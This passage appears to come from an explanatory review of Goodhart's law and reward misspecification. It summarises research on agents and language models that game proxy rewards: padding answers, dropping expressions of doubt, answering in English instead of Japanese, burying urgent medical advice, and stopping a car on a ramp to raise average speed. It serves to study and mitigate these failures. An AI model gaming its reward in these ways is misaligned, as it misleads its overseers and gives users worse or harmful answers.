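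Designers who want to reward progress can avoid the trap by rewarding changes instead of states. Marklund and colleagues point to a 1999 method by Andrew Ng and colleagues that adds such rewards without changing which policies are better. In the three-state example, the agent would gain 1 point on entering the instrumental goal and lose it on leaving, with nothing extra for staying. The gain and loss cancel over a full trip, so the agent has no reason to wait there. But the designer must know which part of the reward is for progress, and a reward learned from people's choices doesn't separate that part from the rest.

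## Extremal Goodhart: when the proxy stops tracking the goal

Designers can compare a proxy with people's judgments only in situations they have already seen. The two may agree well there even if the proxy has the wrong weights or leaves something out. An agent that optimizes the proxy searches for situations with unusually high scores, where the two may no longer agree.

Extremal Goodhart is one form of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made the original observation about British monetary policy in 1975. *Goodhart Taxonomy* (Garrabrant, 2017) argues that at least four mechanisms make measures fail under optimization. In the extremal form, situations where the proxy is extremely high may be very different from the ordinary ones where people saw it rise and fall with the goal. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes the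 same failure as selection that pushes the world into a region where old relationships no longer hold.

### Tall basketball players

Regressional Goodhart is a milder mechanism, in which selecting for a high proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. In Garrabrant's example, height helps in basketball and correlates with ability, but the best player at the time was only 6 feet 3 inches tall, and a random 7-foot person in their 20s would probably not play as well. A coach who picks players by height does better than one who picks at random, but the players will be less skilled than their height suggests.

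The simplest model of this is U = V + X, where U is the proxy, V is the goal and X is independent noise. If V and X both follow normal distributions with a mean of zero, then among cases with a proxy value of u, the average goal is

u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)),

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If the two variances are equal, the average goal is half the proxy value. A score of 4 goes with an average goal of 2, and a score of 6 with an average of 3. The proxy overstates the goal, but the option with the highest score is still the best bet.

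The extremal example is Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record. He grew to 8 feet 11 inches because of a pituitary disorder, needed leg braces to walk and had little feeling in his legs and feet. Among ordinary people, taller players tend to be better at basketball, but the disorder that made Wadlow so tall would also have made it hard for him to play at all. A coach who picked the tallest person in the world would have done worse than one who picked a seven-foot player.

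Regressional Goodhart can also be serious if the noise is not normal. According to *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, optimizing hard is safe if the error is light-tailed, but not if it is heavy-tailed, meaning huge errors are fairly common. The highest scores can then come almost entirely from error, and the average value of the goal can fall back to what it would have been with no selection.

### A normal distribution with a cut-off

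Garrabrant's mathematical example of extremal Goodhart starts with a proxy U and a goal V that are correlated and normally distributed. He then removes all points outside a disc centered on the average. The edge of the disc represents a limit on what is possible, and its shape is unrelated to the correlation. An agent draws points at random and keeps the one with the highest proxy value, so drawing more points means more optimization pressure.

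Suppose U and V each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, their correlation is 0.8, and the disc has radius 3.

| Highest proxy value found | Draws needed, roughly | Average goal with no cut-off | Average goal with the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2.1 | 130 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 2.7 | 15,000 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 2.9 | 1 million | 2.3 | 0.6 |
| 3 | no finite number | 2.4 | 0 |

Without the cut-off, the average goal would keep rising with the proxy, but with it, the average goal peaks after about 130 draws. Points that follow the correlation, with a goal of 0.8 times the proxy, lie outside the disc once the proxy exceeds about 2.3. Beyond that, the agent can find higher proxy values only at points where the goal is lower than the correlation predicts. At a proxy value of 3, the disc contains only one point, and its goal is 0 whatever the correlation.

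A goal value of 0 is the average over all the points, so the agent ends up no worse off than if it had picked at random. One commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objected, about the heavy-tailed case, that an outcome should count as catastrophic only if it is much worse than average. On the disc, the point with the highest proxy value has an average goal value, but in a feasible set with a different shape it could have a terrible one.

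The overall correlation barely reflects how the proxy behaves near the edge, because points there are so rare. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with a language model that has three possible outputs. Two appear 49% of the time each. One of these has an acceptability of 0.9 and a reward of 0.62, and the other has an acceptability of 0.6 and a reward of 0.48. The third output appears 2% of the time and has the lowest acceptability, 0.4, but the highest reward, 0.64.

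Across the model's normal output, the correlation between reward and acceptability is 0.88. If the model generates four outputs and keeps the one with the highest reward, average acceptability rises from 0.74 to 0.84. If it generates 100, the rare output is among them 87% of the time, and average acceptability falls to 0.47.

### Corners and extremal Goodhart

The corner theorem shows where to find a maximum of a linear reward, but not whether people will like the result. Extremal Goodhart concerns how the proxy relates to the goal at that maximum. The proxy can still track the goal when the maximum is at a corner, and it can stop tracking the goal at a maximum that isn't a corner.

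Suppose the delivery robot's customers do value speed and tidiness at 3x + 2y, so the true value is linear and identical to the proxy. The robot still puts all 10 units of effort into speed. This choice is extreme, but it is also the best one for the customers, so an extreme result is not enough to show that a proxy has failed.

Suppose a car can drive at any speed s from 0 to 60. The passengers' true comfort is −(s − 30)², which is highest at 30, but the designer's proxy is −(s − 50)², which is highest at 50. Both rise with speed up to 30, so tests in that range would not reveal the error. A car that maximizes the proxy drives at 50, where comfort is −400, the same as at 10. This is extremal Goodhart without a corner, since 50 is below the car's maximum of 60.

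Extremal Goodhart can occur even when the true value is linear. In the cut-off example, the goal and the proxy are the two coordinates of a point, so both are linear. In the recommender system whose proxy covered two of its four features, the proxy and the true value were both plain sums. In both cases, a limit on what was possible turned a useful proxy into a harmful one.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) classifies cases by what happens to the goal as the proxy rises. There is no Goodhart effect if the proxy stays informative and the goal reaches its maximum, as with the customers who value 3x + 2y. In the benign case, the goal stops being correlated with the proxy but keeps rising. In the strong case, the goal falls, as in the cut-off example after about 130 draws.

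### A straight line fitted to slow driving

A linear reward learned from data can lead to a corner and to extremal Goodhart at once. Take the same passengers, with a true comfort of −(s − 30)². A designer collects comfort ratings at speeds spread evenly from 10 to 25 and fits the straight line with the smallest average squared error:

predicted comfort = 25s − 612.5.

The line rises by 25 points per unit of speed, which is the slope of the true curve at a speed of 17.5, the middle of the data. It fits the data very well, with a correlation of 0.99 between predicted and true comfort and a maximum error of 37.5 points, while true comfort ranges from −400 to −25.

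The reward would look even better if tested on choices. The passengers prefer the faster of any two speeds between 10 and 25, so a reward with any positive weight on speed predicts every choice correctly. More comparisons from the same range couldn't reveal the problem.

The learned reward is linear with a positive weight on speed, so the car always drives as fast as it can. The result depends on its top speed.

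| Top speed | Predicted comfort at that speed | True comfort at that speed |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 12.5 | −25 |
| 30 | 137.5 | 0 |
| 40 | 387.5 | −100 |
| 50 | 637.5 | −400 |
| 60 | 887.5 | −900 |

With a top speed of 30, the car drives at 30 and the passengers are as comfortable as possible. With a top speed of 60, it drives at 60 and comfort is −900, far below the −400 at the slowest speed in the data. The car drives at its top speed in both cases because the reward is linear, but the second outcome is so much worse because the line stops tracking comfort above 30.

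Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of failure model insufficiency. A simplified relationship is roughly right in the region where people observed it, and selection then moves away from that region. In machine learning, they write, this often happens when designers assume a low-degree polynomial because the higher-order terms are small in the data. Here, the true comfort is

−156.25 + 25(s − 17.5) − (s − 17.5)².

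Within the data, the squared term subtracts at most 56 points, while the linear term adds or subtracts up to 188. At a speed of 60, the linear term adds about 1,060 points and the squared term subtracts about 1,810.

With exact ratings, a designer could recover the true comfort function by fitting a quadratic curve to the same data, and the car would drive at 30. Noise in the ratings would make this harder, because the curvature accounts for only about 2% of the variation in comfort between speeds of 10 and 25.

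Collecting ratings over a wider range doesn't help if the designer still fits a straight line. As with the mini-golf robot, no straight line can peak at a speed in the middle. With speeds spread evenly from 10 to 49, the slope is 1, and the car still drives at 60. With speeds from 10 to 60, the slope is −10, and the car drives as slowly as it can.

A more flexible curve may also fail if the relationship changes outside the range of the data, which Manheim and Garrabrant call a change in regime. They give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. Someone could learn exactly how measured wind speed relates to damage in ordinary weather and still be badly wrong about the damage from a hurricane.

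Garrabrant advises choosing an option with a high proxy value, but not one so high that it leads to conditions drastically different from those where people learned the proxy. One way to do this is quantilization, picking at random from the best-scoring fraction of ordinary options. If the car picks from the fastest 10% of speeds in the data, it drives between 23.5 and 25, and the average comfort is about −33. This avoids the disaster at 60, but the car also never drives at 30, which is better.

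### Answer length as an early example

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives an example involving answer length. Suppose longer answers are always better in the data used to train a reward model. The reward model may then learn that longer is better without limit, although beyond some length extra text no longer improves the answer. The researchers had seen this problem in other experiments, where optimized models produced very long answers even when a short one would have been preferable.

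Their main experiments measured how the true value changes as a language model optimizes a proxy. A reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. The researchers used its choices to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, as proxies. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, both with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

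With both methods, the large reward model's score first rose and later fell. For best-of-n sampling, it followed the formula

d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how much the distribution of answers has changed, and α and β are constants for each proxy. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. The researchers found this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it also predicted the results of a later test with n up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the decline set in later.

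With normally distributed noise, regressional Goodhart alone would make the true score rise steadily with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues therefore expected extremal Goodhart to be the main cause of the fall in the true score. They also linked it to omitted features, likening a reward model that omits a relevant feature to the incomplete objectives studied by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. In the length example, a reward model that rewards length but gives no weight to conciseness provides no incentive to stop writing.

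This explanation is plausible, but the experiments did not isolate length or any other feature. Gao and colleagues also describe another way that length could mislead a reward model. Informative answers may tend to be both long and good, but padding an answer doesn't make it more informative. They call this causal Goodhart and expected it to behave much like regressional Goodhart.

### Whether reward models still overvalue length

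Later studies found that reward models still respond to surface features, but newer ones don't always favor length. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, 2025) tested four reward models and three general-purpose language models acting as judges. They rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user or vagueness, while trying to keep everything else the same. Three people then judged each of 100 pairs of answers per feature.

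The reward models scored the longer version higher 60.1% of the time and the more structured version higher 89.5% of the time. Across all five features, their preferences differed from those of the majority of people in 39.4% of cases. A strong preference is not always a mistake, since the models favored structured answers about as often as people did. For jargon and vagueness, however, their preferences differed from people's more than half the time.

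These preferences seem to come from the training data. When only one of two answers had list formatting, people chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one had jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. A reward model can learn such a tendency from ordinary answers and then apply it to answers that exaggerate the feature. On the rewritten answers, the features had an average correlation of 0.36 with the reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's.

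*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that the direction of the length bias depended on the reward model. It tested the models on school math problems, pairing an incorrect answer with a correct one that was either concise (171 words on average) or padded (477 words). An older model did no better than chance when the correct answer was concise, but usually chose the correct answer when it was padded. Several newer models had the opposite bias and were more likely to prefer the incorrect answer when the correct one was padded. Their developers had trained them on data meant to remove the preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected.

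On a broader benchmark, one of the newer models still gave higher rewards to longer answers, with a correlation of 0.27, though some of those answers may have deserved them. Other biases were more consistent. All five reward models preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer with an expression of doubt. Adding doubt to a correct answer reduced the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average.

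*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists other features that reward models can favor, including exclamation marks and bold text. These features are simple to count, and a language model can easily produce any number of them.

### Penalizing length directly

An obvious repair is to subtract points for length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tried this with a small language model and one of the newer reward models. They trained on

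(reward model's score) − λ × (number of tokens)/100,

where a token is a word or part of a word, and λ was 0, 4 or 8. This adds a linear term for a named feature to a reward that is otherwise a neural network.

As λ rose from 0 to 8, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, but on open-ended factual questions it fell from 0.56 to 0.41. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and became a worse predictor of whether its answers were right. Training without the penalty left both accuracy and confidence at their original levels.

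Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the penalty redirected optimization pressure from length to confidence. Expressions of doubt add words, and reward models tend to score them lower, so dropping them both reduces the length penalty and tends to raise the reward model's score. The comparison with λ = 0 shows that the penalty reduced accuracy, but not that it did so through overconfidence. Shorter answers may also have left the model less room to work out the facts.

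Removing the average effect of length is also unreliable. In a re-test on one set of prompts, a published correction reduced the overall correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04, but afterward all four newer reward models favored shorter answers among those to the same prompt. On math problems, all five models favored longer answers after the correction. Training compares a language model's answers with others to the same prompt, so the overall correlation is the wrong thing to check.

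### A weighted sum of written criteria

Some developers have replaced the single score of a reward model with a rubric, a list of written criteria for each prompt. A language model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. This is a linear reward over named features, each with a value of 0 or 1.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) classified nearly 13,000 such criteria. Criteria that rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting, made up 90.2% of the total weight. Only 8.6% went to criteria that checked whether statements were true or penalized unwanted content. Listing what a good answer should include is much easier than listing every way it could be misleading or bloated.

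The researchers then trained a language model on medical questions, using an accurate checker. Its answers became much longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. Three leading language models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without it.

| Quality, rated from 1 to 7 | Change after training |
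|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

Bharadwaj and colleagues found that language models acting as judges can have a length bias, but this can't explain the result, because without the rubric the judges preferred the original model's shorter answers. The link between the rubric's lopsided weights and the decline in quality is only a correlation. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test rebalancing the weights, and they trained only one model for each setting.

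They also saw a rise and fall like the one in the speed example. With a cheaper, less accurate checker, the training reward kept rising, but the score on a separate medical benchmark peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the accurate checker, the benchmark score was still improving when training ended. That benchmark also uses a rubric that gives most of its weight to including things, so it could miss much of the decline that judges noticed when they didn't use a rubric.

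## How extremes appear as optimization gets stronger

The corner theorem describes where a perfect maximizer of a linear reward ends up. Trained agents start somewhere else, and training may stop before they get there. During training, the proxy and the true value can rise together for a long time before they diverge.

### The turn at the wall

Karwowski and colleagues explain the rise and fall with the polytope of occupancy measures, in which each point represents how often a policy takes each action in each state. They model training as steepest ascent, which always changes behavior in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. They expect most training algorithms to follow a roughly similar path.

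Suppose the delivery robot has only two features, speed x and tidiness y, with the usual 10 units of effort and proxy of 3x + 2y. Its customers' true value is x + 2y, which is also linear but has different weights. The robot starts at (0, 0). The proxy rises fastest when the robot adds 3 units of speed for every 2 of tidiness, so it moves in that direction until it runs out of effort at (6, 4). It can still raise the proxy by giving up tidiness for speed, so it moves along the effort limit until it reaches the corner at (10, 0).

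| Point | Proxy score | True value | Proxy gain per unit of distance traveled |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | |
| (6, 4) | 26 | 14 | 3.6 |
| (10, 0) | 30 | 10 | 0.7 |

The true value rises to 14 and then falls to 10. The proxy includes both features, and both functions are linear, so wrong weights and a limit on effort are enough to produce the fall.

Each reward's weights can be drawn as an arrow. As long as the angle between the two arrows is below 90°, the true value rises until the path meets the first wall of the polytope. The path then turns, and the true value may start to fall. It can fall only if the angle between the two rewards is larger than the angle between the proxy and a line perpendicular to the wall. In the example, these angles are 30° and 11°. Meeting this condition doesn't guarantee a fall. If the customers' true value were 3x + y, the angle between the rewards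 would be 15°, still more than 11°, but the true value would keep rising along the wall, from 22 to 30.

In a larger polytope, the path meets many walls and turns at each one. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy gain per unit of distance never increases along the path. Late in training, the agent therefore changes its behavior a lot for small gains in the proxy, and each new turn is more likely to lower the true value.

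### How often the true value fell

Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small simulated worlds, including grids, grids beside a cliff, branching trees and randomly generated worlds with up to 512 states. In each world they drew two random rewards, used one as the true value, and blended it with the other in different proportions to make ten proxies. They then increased the optimization pressure by making the policy less and less random.

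The true value rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. This figure depends on which worlds and proxies the researchers sampled, so it doesn't estimate how often real systems fail. Blending mostly changes a reward's weights without removing any, so wrong weights alone probably caused many of the falls.

### A stopping rule and its price

If the true value falls only after a turn, an agent can avoid the fall by stopping in time. The difficulty is that the designer doesn't know the true value. Karwowski and colleagues ask instead for an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the proxy and the true value. Training stops when the proxy gain per unit of distance falls below

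sin θ × (length of the proxy's arrow).

Until then, no true value within the angle θ can be falling. The delivery robot's arrow has length √13, or about 3.6, so with θ = 30° the threshold is 1.8. The first leg of the path gains 3.6 per unit of distance and the second only 0.7, so the robot stops at (6, 4), where the true value peaks at 14.

The rule is cautious because it protects against every true value within the angle. If the customers really wanted 3x + 2y, the robot would still stop at (6, 4), and they would get 26 instead of 30.

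In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall, but it also gave up a lot of true value.

| Type of world | Average true value lost | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly generated | 10% | 0.1% |
| Branching trees | 20–21% | 9–10% |
| Grids | 29–31% | 21–22% |
| Grids with a penalty-free path | 41% | 36–37% |
| Grids beside a cliff | 44% | 42–44% |

The ranges cover two ways of varying optimization pressure. Losses tended to be smaller when the proxy was close to the true value. Some runs did better with the rule than without it, but in a quarter of the cliff runs the rule lost more than 70% of the true value.

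The guarantee also depends on θ. If the designer underestimates this angle, the true value may fall as far as it would have without the rule. The method needs occupancy measures, which take a lot of computation to estimate in large environments. Karwowski and colleagues recommend it mainly where avoiding a fall is essential.

### Cars that stop on the ramp

In larger simulations, a stronger agent can find behavior that a weaker one misses. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) simulated a highway with an on-ramp, where a neural network controlled some of the cars and a standard model of human driving controlled the rest. The true objective was to keep commutes short and acceleration gentle. The proxy replaced commute time with the cars' average speed.

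Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. The many cars on the highway no longer had to make room, so average speed rose. Average commute time also rose, because the passengers on the ramp were stuck. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes the same result in its version of the simulation, where the stopped car blocks the cars behind it and the average commute grows for as long as they wait.

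Stopping can score higher than merging. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 cars are driving on the highway at 30 meters per second and one car is waiting on the ramp. If it merges, all 21 cars drive at 28, so the average speed is 28. If it stays on the ramp, the average is 20 × 30 / 21, or about 28.6. Merging would score higher only if it slowed the traffic by less than about 1.4 meters per second.

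Average speed is a linear function of the cars' speeds, so small gains for 20 cars can make up for a complete stop by one. Measured by travel time, stopping that car is much worse than letting it merge, because merging delays each highway car by about 2 seconds over one kilometer, while the stopped car never arrives. The harm came from replacing travel time with average speed, but sacrificing one car raised the reward because the average is linear.

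Once the networks passed a certain size, the proxy score suddenly jumped and the true value dropped, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. Smaller networks gave little warning of this, because their cars merged normally. However, each point in this comparison is a separately trained network, so the results don't directly show one agent changing its behavior at a threshold. The larger networks may have found a solution that the smaller ones could not find or carry out.

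### Nine proxies in four environments

The traffic proxy was unusually bad. It was the only one with a negative correlation between proxy and true value among the cases where Pan and colleagues measured it. They built nine proxies in all, for traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game, and compared networks of different sizes. The counts below group their results by type of error.

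| Error in the proxy | Number of proxies | True value fell in larger networks | Fall was sudden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Different or missing quantities | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Measurement in only part of the environment | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Wrong weights did less damage than the other errors, but nine hand-built proxies are too few to establish a general pattern. The result also depends on how one measures optimization pressure. For example, one proxy in the Atari game gave too little weight to smooth movement. With that proxy, larger networks did not lower the true value, but longer training first raised it and then lowered it.

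One pandemic proxy reward included public health and the severity of restrictions but left out political cost. A larger network imposed restrictions earlier than a smaller one, before there were many visible signs of infection. This kept both hospital use and average restrictions low, but it had a political cost.

Stronger optimization sometimes helped. A second Atari proxy rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, but the true objective was the game score. Agents with larger networks flew better, survived longer and earned more points for passing checkpoints. A few agents instead exploited a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level.

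Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Each detector they report did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one of the five tasks.

### Planning for the worst weights

If designers know the features but not the weights, they can train an agent to do well under any plausible weights. Liu, Sun and Zheng tried this in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (April 2026). They start with a reference policy, such as one that imitates human drivers, and assume that the proxy and the true value have a correlation of r across the situations this policy visits. Elsewhere, the two can differ by any amount. The agent is trained to maximize its score under whichever reward satisfying this condition gives it the lowest score. In the linear version, that reward must also be a weighted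 sum of known features, with no negative weights.

The experiments used five environments: traffic, a pandemic, insulin dosing, a garden of tomato plants and a language model. They applied the linear version only to the first two. The traffic proxy weighted speed at 1, acceleration at 1 and headway (the gap between cars) at 0.1, and the true value replaced speed with commute time. The pandemic proxy weighted infections at 10, lower restrictions at 0.1 and smooth policy changes at 0.01, and the true value added political cost at 10.

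The comparison agents were trained with an earlier method from Laidlaw and colleagues, which maximizes the proxy but penalizes behavior that differs from the reference policy. Higher scores are better.

| Policy | True value, traffic | True value, pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −1,004 | −12.0 |
| Proxy with a penalty for difference | −666 | −12.8 |
| Worst case over all rewards | −750 | −11.0 |
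| Worst case over linear rewards | −675 | −9.9 |

In the pandemic test, the agent penalized for unfamiliar behavior raised its proxy score from −12.0 to −10.6, while its true value fell below that of the reference policy. The penalty therefore didn't prevent the agent from exploiting the proxy's omission of political cost. The linear worst-case method gave the best result in this test, even though its feature list also lacked political cost.

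Knowing the features helps protect the linear agent against wrong weights, but much of that benefit disappears when the worst-case reward can include a feature missing from the list. On a scale where the reference policy scores 0, the linear agent scored 0.65 in the pandemic environment under the worst weights for the three proxy features. Adding political cost to those features lowered its worst score to −0.17. In the traffic environment, replacing speed with commute time lowered the worst score from 0.20 to −0.12.

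The general version's results also depended on the assumed correlation, r. Liu and colleagues tried nine values in traffic, and only 0.3 and 0.4 produced a higher true value than the reference policy. They chose 0.3 because it gave the best worst-case score, which can be computed without knowing the true value. The main comparison doesn't include an agent that only maximized the proxy, so it doesn't show how extreme such an agent's behavior would have been.

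### Language models that stopped writing Japanese

Developers often train language models on several scores at once. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method, the model writes several answers to the same prompt. The algorithm adds up each answer's scores, subtracts the group's average total and divides by the standard deviation of the group's totals. Training then makes answers with above-average totals more likely.

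In *MO-GRPO* (2025), Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues used this method to train small language models to translate English into easily readable Japanese. The reward was the plain sum of a translation-accuracy score and a readability score. In all three models they tested, readability rose and accuracy fell. For Llama, readability went from 0.67 to 0.90 and accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60. It learned to avoid difficult Japanese words, and eventually stopped using Japanese characters altogether and answered in English.

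More optimization pressure widened the gap between readability and accuracy. With another model, increasing the number of answers per prompt from two to six raised readability from 0.77 to 0.87 and lowered accuracy from 0.67 to 0.64.

The researchers attribute the failure to unequal variance. If two scores are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the training signal are

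1/√26 ≈ 0.20 and 5/√26 ≈ 0.98.

The second score therefore largely determines which answers the training reinforces, even though both scores have a weight of 1. In the translation task, readability varied more than accuracy. Ichihara and colleagues' remedy, MO-GRPO, divides each score by its own standard deviation before adding them. In the example, this makes both correlations 0.71.

They also tried a different repair in an English-to-Chinese translation task, where they added a large penalty for output that wasn't in Chinese. The table shows the results for Llama. A language model judged whether each translation was better than the original model's, so 50% means no improvement.

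| Training | Output not in Chinese | Judge preferred it to the original model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 50% |
| Plain sum | 68.7% | 33.2% |
| Rescaled scores | 5.6% | 71.7% |
| Plain sum with a language penalty | 1.2% | 71.5% |
| Rescaled scores with a language penalty | 0.6% | 74.0% |

Either repair alone reversed the harm, so both unequal variance and omission contributed. The original readability score didn't require Chinese, and readability had too much influence for the accuracy score to make up for that. Both repairs still add the scores together, so linearity alone can't explain the failure. Rescaling amounts to choosing new weights, and Ichihara and colleagues got similar results in the Japanese task by fixing the scale in advance.

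Equal influence isn't always what people want. In an instruction-following task, the researchers combined a reward model that tends to favor long answers with a score for staying near a reference length. Plain GRPO raised the reward model's score and lowered the length score, while the rescaled version left both almost unchanged. The researchers consider this the right outcome for two conflicting goals, but it also means training achieved very little.

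Adding scores before normalizing them also discards information. *BalCapRL* (2026), a study of image captioning, proves that plain GRPO can't distinguish between combinations of scores with the same weighted sum. If accuracy and style have equal weights, an answer that scores 1 for accuracy and 0 for style gets the same training signal as one with the scores reversed. *GDPO* (2026) points out that when one of two answers has a total of 0, normalization gives the other the same signal whether its total is 1 or 2. In one of that paper's experiments with plain GRPO, the correctness score began to decline after about 400 training steps. Unequal progress doesn't always lead to a decline, though. In a *SAW* (2026) experiment with equal weights, correctness leveled off quickly while the formatting score was still changing.

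### The same criteria, added or grouped

Rubrics allow a more direct test of linearity, because researchers can keep the same criteria and change only how the criteria are combined. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports such a test with medical questions. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter language model, rewarding each answer by the weighted share of criteria it met. They then measured appropriateness with separate criteria, written by physicians and not used in training.

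Rubric coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Answers became four times as long. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained model gave a 10,900-character reply that failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. One criterion was that the advice to seek care not be buried in text.

A weighted sum gives credit for each criterion separately, so meeting easy criteria can make up for missing the most important one. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, one of which is sending an urgent case to the emergency room. An answer that does this and meets four other criteria scores 0.5, while an answer that fails to do it but meets eight others scores 0.8.

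In a test on 300 cases before any training, adding the name of a relevant item to an answer, with no analysis, raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase could change it.

They then put the same criteria, word for word, into groups and gave credit for a group only if the answer met all of its criteria. This makes the reward nonlinear. In the invented rubric, put the emergency advice in a group with three other criteria. If the model meets each of those three half the time, independently, making the emergency advice 10 percentage points more likely raises the expected reward by

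0.1 × 0.4 × 0.5³ = 0.005.

If it meets each of them 90% of the time, the same improvement is worth 0.029, whereas in a plain sum it is always worth 0.01. Isolated easy points lose most of their value, and completing a nearly finished group becomes worth much more.

Grouping recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness without changing the wording of the criteria, which is good evidence that adding the criteria up caused part of the damage. In tests of other explanations, cutting the length of the answers by 42% did not restore appropriateness, and a different judge ranked the methods in the same order. A stronger penalty for departing from the original model helped only once the model had stopped learning.

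Missing criteria probably explain some of the rest, since none ruled out burying the key advice or recommending a needless, risky test. The full method rewrites each group of criteria as a single description and adds a condition that cancels the group's credit, such as delaying urgent care. It raised appropriateness to 36.8 and coverage to 35.0, but appropriateness stayed well below the untrained model's 54.1. The method adds up the scores of two to five groups, so an answer can still make up for failing one group by doing well on another.

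Mahmoud and colleagues had attributed a similar decline to rubrics that omit important failures. The two explanations are compatible, since a model can easily gain points both by neglecting an important criterion and by doing harm that no criterion covers.

The effect also varied by subject. When two judges compared answers without seeing a rubric, they preferred the untrained model in medicine. They favored the trained model in dialogue and nearly always preferred it in writing, but disagreed with each other in science. Adding up criteria seems to do more harm when one decision matters much more than the rest of the answer.

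*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes hiding some of the criteria at random during training so that a model can't rely on any single one. If every criterion has the same weight and the algorithm always hides the same number, an answer's expected score is the same as under the full rubric. The highest-scoring answers would therefore be the same too, and any benefit would have to come from how the model learns.

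### Errors that grow during training

Even a well-designed rubric depends on the accuracy of its checker. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how often three stronger language models all rejected the credit that a model had just begun to receive for a criterion. With a weak checker, this rejection rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a strong checker, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

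About a third of the mistakes gave credit for meeting only part of a criterion. The mix of mistakes barely changed during training, so the model seems to have exploited the same weaknesses more often instead of finding new kinds. These mistakes are separate from linearity and omission, because they would occur however the algorithm combined the criteria.

The researchers could also tell when the model had stopped improving without using the stronger judges. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without it. In all four main runs, this gap was smallest within 100 training steps of the peak in the stronger judges' scores. The training reward did not show when improvement had stopped, since it was highest at or near the end of every run.
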